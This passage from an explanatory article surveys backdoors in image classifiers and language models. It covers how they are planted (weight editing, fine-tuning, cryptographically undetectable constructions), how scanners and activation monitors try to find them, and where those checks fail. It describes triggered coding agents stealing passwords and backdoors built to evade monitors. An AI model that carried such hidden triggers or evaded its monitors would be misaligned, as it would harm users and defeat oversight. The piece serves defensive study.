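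The training adjusted about 43 million parameters, equal to 0.6% of the original model's size. Most of the backdoor seemed to be in the later layers. But when the researchers removed the changes there, the trigger still worked 77% of the time, down from 100%, so a defender who deleted the most suspicious part would have achieved little.

Microsoft's Lazarus technique adds a backdoor without any training. An attacker who can edit the stored weights changes neurons that rarely activate so that they detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that fewer than ten neurons were enough. In one example, the trigger was a change of date. Someone other than the model's publisher could get this access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, even if the company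 using the model built it itself.

### Whether criminals use them

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, which is a fair reason to doubt that they are much of a concern for the marketplace. At least one such model is publicly available. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a slightly modified first layer. Its maker put the weights on Hugging Face and invited readers to look for the backdoor. This shows that a hub can host backdoored weights, but BadSeek is an openly labelled demonstration, not an attack on the people who download it.

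There is little evidence on whether a criminal has ever published a model with a harmful backdoor in its weights. Microsoft has not seen any attackers use Lazarus, but Lazarus is only one technique. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models, but these relied on altered chat templates, and the scan could not have detected a backdoor in the weights.

Criminals do have good reasons to prefer other methods. A thief who hides a program in a model package can steal someone's passwords the same day. The knife seller has to persuade the marketplace to use his encoder, the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning, and the trigger has to survive whatever processing the marketplace applies to photographs. If each step had a 30% chance of success, he would succeed less than 3% of the time.

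Coding agents make this argument less reassuring. The victim is the person who downloads the model, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a product. The model can run commands as soon as the trigger appears. The attacker could put a trigger phrase in a web page or file that the agent is likely to read, or use a date as the trigger and not have to deliver anything.

The lack of a well-known case is stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. If a popular model were stealing passwords from thousands of agents, someone would probably notice the network traffic, so the lack of reports is some evidence that such backdoors aren't widespread. But a backdoor that let a few knives through a marketplace's filter would look like an ordinary classification error, and the marketplace would have little reason to investigate.

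## What testing a downloaded model can establish

The marketplace's engineers want to know whether somebody trained a backdoor into the encoder they downloaded. They have the model and some photographs they labelled themselves, but not the publisher's training data.

### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Most engineers would start by measuring accuracy. Suppose the finished classifier recognises the knife in all 3,000 of their knife photographs. They can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar photographs. But none of the 3,000 had the knife seller's blue square, so the test doesn't show how the classifier will treat his photographs.

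Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), planted backdoors in four image classifiers, with a small white square as the trigger, and trained a clean version of each for comparison:

| Task | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| German traffic signs | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
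| Faces of 65 people | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

Someone who also had the clean model might have suspected a problem from the 2.62-point drop in the last row, but people who download a model seldom have a clean version to compare it with.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 16 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels each, which gives

256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns

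at a single position in the picture. A computer that tested a billion patterns a second would need about 10²² years. The number somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a backdoor often responds to patterns that merely resemble its trigger, but the engineers still need a better method than guessing.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang and colleagues use the gradient to search for the trigger. For each label yₜ, they look for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture:

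min over m, Δ of J( yₜ, f(A(x, m, Δ)) ) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model, J is the loss, and A pastes the pattern Δ onto the picture x in the area defined by the mask m. The size of the mask is |m|, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks. The search adjusts m and Δ until the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

Wang and colleagues use the gradient attack for defense. They search for the smallest pattern that is still effective. Brown and colleagues computed their toaster patch in much the same way, but they fixed its size and searched for the most effective pattern.

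The search will find some patch for almost every label, because clean models have adversarial patches too. A label whose patch is much smaller than the rest suggests a backdoor. Suppose the patches for five labels cover 12, 70, 76, 80 and 90 pixels. The median is 76, and the sizes differ from it by 64, 6, 0, 4 and 14, so the median difference is 6. Wang and colleagues multiply the median difference by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9 in this example. The smallest patch has an anomaly index of 64/8.9, or 7.2. They treat a label as infected if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

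The method gave all six backdoored models an index above 3 and their six clean originals an index below 2, so it sorted all twelve correctly. It was less precise about which label the attacker had chosen. In a model that recognized 1,283 faces, it flagged the right label and 23 others. The reconstructed triggers also differed from the real ones. In one model, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a patch about a tenth of that size in another part of the picture.

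The method needs the weights and some correctly labelled pictures. It also assumes that the trigger is small and works on pictures of any class, and that most labels are uninfected. Vassilev and colleagues warn in their taxonomy (NIST, 2025) that trigger reconstruction generally assumes a fixed pattern. It may miss a trigger that changes with the picture or one that is an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses.

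The marketplace's more basic problem is that its classifier has only three labels. Suppose a clean classifier needs patches of 58, 75 and 80 pixels. The median difference from the middle value is 5, so the smallest patch gets an index of 17/7.4, or 2.3, which is a false alarm. The engineers could run the test on the original MobileNet, which has a thousand labels, but that would miss a latent backdoor aimed at a label the published model doesn't have.

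### Looking at weights and internal activity

Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. It usually compares the weights with those of models known to be clean. It is fast because nobody has to run the model, but clean models also differ from one another, so unusual statistics don't prove that a model was tampered with.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks at how fine-tuning has changed a language model. It raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. But six clean models are very few, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would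 still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A downloader usually doesn't know the publisher's training settings, and some other setting could easily cause similar false alarms.

Other researchers examine a model's activity, the values its neurons take while it processes an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of the models' activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers could compare prompts with and without the trigger because they knew what it was, but a downloader doesn't know the trigger and can't make that comparison.

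*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Anthropic's sleeper-agent models could tell when a model was about to misbehave, even when their training examples didn't include the trigger. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. According to the review, another family of models, or a backdoor trained to evade the monitor, might not show the same signal.

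A monitor can also reject suspicious inputs while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks prompts sent to models with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added during fine-tuning. It rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and let through 96.59% of clean ones. A service that receives 100,000 clean prompts a day would therefore reject about 3,400 by mistake. That error rate might be tolerable for an agent with access to passwords, but not for most chat services.

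### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest programme on this problem, TrojAI, which began in 2020 and added work on removing backdoors in 2022. Several research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. Testing on unseen models matters because developers can unintentionally tune a detector to the backdoors in their own collection.

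In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis worked best on small models when clean reference models were available, but much worse on large ones. Trigger reconstruction took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Detectors seldom transferred between fields, so a method for images needed substantial work before it could handle text.

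The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model trained on images in which cows nearly always stand on grass may classify any image of grass as a cow. An attacker can exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it. NIST cites a theoretical argument that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the training data without some assumption about the attack.

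A false alarm about a backdoor can therefore reveal a real weakness. If the engineers found that the model labelled any photograph with a wooden chopping board as "kitchenware", they would want to fix the flaw whether or not someone had planted it. But they couldn't accuse the publisher of sabotage on that evidence.

### Scanners for language models

Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of labels. Reese and colleagues call them an unsolved challenge and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids much of the search by getting the model to output its training examples.

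Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next words.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the resulting texts.
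3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and adds each one to ordinary prompts.
4. It ranks the candidates by how the model reacts.

In the last step, the scanner checks for three reactions. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of text influences the others. The pieces of the trigger influence one another but have little influence on the rest of the prompt.

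The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model for which they describe this experiment.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code. These are good results for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But a test on only 13 clean models can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%, and Microsoft's researchers planted all the backdoors.

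Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds. It hasn't been tested on models that handle images, so it can't be relied on to check the marketplace's encoder.

A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested the scanner's main assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor. This suggests that memorised examples are a poor guide to triggers based on tone or meaning, but it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, because the researchers used different sampling settings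 from Microsoft's.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (2026), tested an easier case, in which the defender knows what the backdoor does, such as making the model answer harmful requests. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and used GCG, a gradient attack for text, to search for a phrase with that effect. GCG found many phrases that made the models break their rules, but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured the curvature of the model's response recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

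They argue that defenders need this knowledge because every language model has countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something like a backdoor, but a harmless one. This is a strong argument against expecting a scanner to recognise every malicious behaviour. Scanning without a known objective can still be useful, since Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-output backdoors in its tests that way.

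Someone without access to the weights has even less information to test with. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, to see whether it produces its own trigger. Across six models, the method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, 100 rounds would detect 89% of backdoored models but also flag 16% of clean ones. The real figures would differ because success varied between models and both false alarms came from the same model.

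Some scanners can't establish that a model is clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labelled clean models "suspicious" in its first trial of three backdoored and five clean models. During development, a harmless tutorial about a common way of encoding data caused another false alarm.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better tests still couldn't find every backdoor, if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold.

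They consider a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. An honest supplier trains a classifier h. A dishonest one produces another classifier h̃ and a secret key, with which he can change any input x slightly into an x′ that gets the opposite label:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying all 2¹²⁸ patches.

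Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.
2. If they exist, so do digital signatures that nobody can forge without the private key.
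3. The supplier adds a part to the model that reads some of the input as a message and some as a signature. If the signature is valid, this part changes the answer. Otherwise the model answers as before.
4. Any input on which the original and the backdoored model differ must therefore contain a valid signature. A tester who found one would have forged a signature, which step 2 rules out.

A 512-bit signature, a common length, would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 150,528 numbers in the knife seller's photograph. Each of those 512 numbers would change by at most one brightness step, so nobody would see the difference.

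This construction is undetectable to someone who can only send queries and read the answers, but an engineer with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. She still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

A second construction survives inspection of the weights, but only in a much simpler kind of model. The classifier is

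h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where training sets the weights wᵢ, while the supplier draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never trains them. A dishonest supplier draws these random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the terms of the sum were 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, the total would change from 0.7 to −0.7, and the label would change with it.

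Detecting the hidden pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. This holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hard problem, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of neuron.

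| | Signature construction | Random-feature constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Undetectable to someone who can only send queries | Yes | Yes |
| Undetectable to someone who has the weights | Not proved | Yes |
| Others can copy the trigger after seeing it used | No | Yes |
| Survives fine-tuning | Can be made to | Left open |

The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from a robustness test. Suppose an ideal training method produced a classifier h with no adversarial examples, and a supplier planted an undetectable backdoor in a copy, h̃. Every input to h̃ has an adversarial example, which the supplier can compute with the key. No efficient test can approve h and reject h̃, because such a test would detect the backdoor. With the signature construction, AutoAttack couldn't find any of the adversarial examples that the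 backdoor adds, even though it uses the weights, because each one contains a signature that AutoAttack can't forge.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. They are right that no efficient test can guarantee that an arbitrary classifier from an untrusted supplier is clean. Some backdoors are still detectable; Neural Cleanse, for example, found all six it was tested on. The proof for a tester who has the weights doesn't cover deep networks such as MobileNet, in which training adjusts every layer. The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to an attacker who only poisons training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title.

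### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The engineers can make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and altered photographs get nearly the same average. This works for any model, however maliciously its supplier built it, but the engineers need to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. More noise makes the classifier less accurate. The noise would probably destroy a faint signature in the lowest bits, though an attacker who expected it could store the signature in a more durable form. A bright blue square would be much harder to mask with noise.

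*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) further explores how to remove a backdoor without detecting it. This can be possible when, for example, the correct answers follow a linear rule F, with F(x) = F(x + r) − F(r) for every r. A user who wants the answer for x can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract. The model never receives the attacker's exact input, so a trigger hidden in x is unlikely to work. This method can't be used to check whether a photograph shows a knife, because no such rule connects the pixels to the answer.

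Goldwasser and colleagues prove that retraining, a more familiar remedy, can fail completely. A supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and gradient descent never changes it. The supplier protects the weights with error correction. For instance, a network could store a weight of 2 three times and use the median. Changing any one copy to 2.1 leaves the median at 2, so the gradient for every copy is zero.

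Engineers who fine-tuned such a network would probably notice that nothing had changed. If they trained only a new last layer, as the marketplace did, they would have no reason to notice. Training from random weights would avoid the problem, but the marketplace has too few photographs for that.

Partial removal is realistic for ordinary backdoors. After reconstructing a trigger, Wang and colleagues can disable the neurons that respond to it or retrain the model to ignore it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions that a form of adversarial training on a language model's internal activity improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

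A supplier could also prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the second construction tampers only with those. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they are more useful to a customer who specifies the training than to one who downloads a finished model.

The engineers can also limit the harm a backdoor could do. A coding agent that can't read passwords can't steal them, whatever its trigger. The marketplace could have moderators check a random 1% of approved listings. A seller who listed 500 knives would then have a 99.3% chance of at least one being checked, however well he hid the backdoor. A seller with a single knife would usually avoid a check, so random checks are better at stopping high-volume sellers than at preventing every sale.

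### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy lists trigger reconstruction and model inspection as defences, but notes that most were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. One kind of inspection requires the defender to train thousands of models for comparison. NIST also lists defences with mathematical guarantees, such as training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. Someone who downloads a model can't use this defence because it requires control of the training. NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

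In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. They also recommend checking where models come from, filtering inputs, and monitoring behaviour after deployment, because no single safeguard is enough. Microsoft likewise presents its scanner as one part of a broader defence.

The advice to combine safeguards fits the evidence, because input filters and limits on access can still help when a scanner misses a backdoor. A certification body could measure accuracy, search for small fixed triggers, run a language-model scanner, and publish how often each test misses known backdoors or flags clean models. But it could not certify that a model has no backdoor. If buyers thought the certificate guaranteed this, it would mislead them as Hugging Face's "Safe" label did on files that none of its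 scanners could read.
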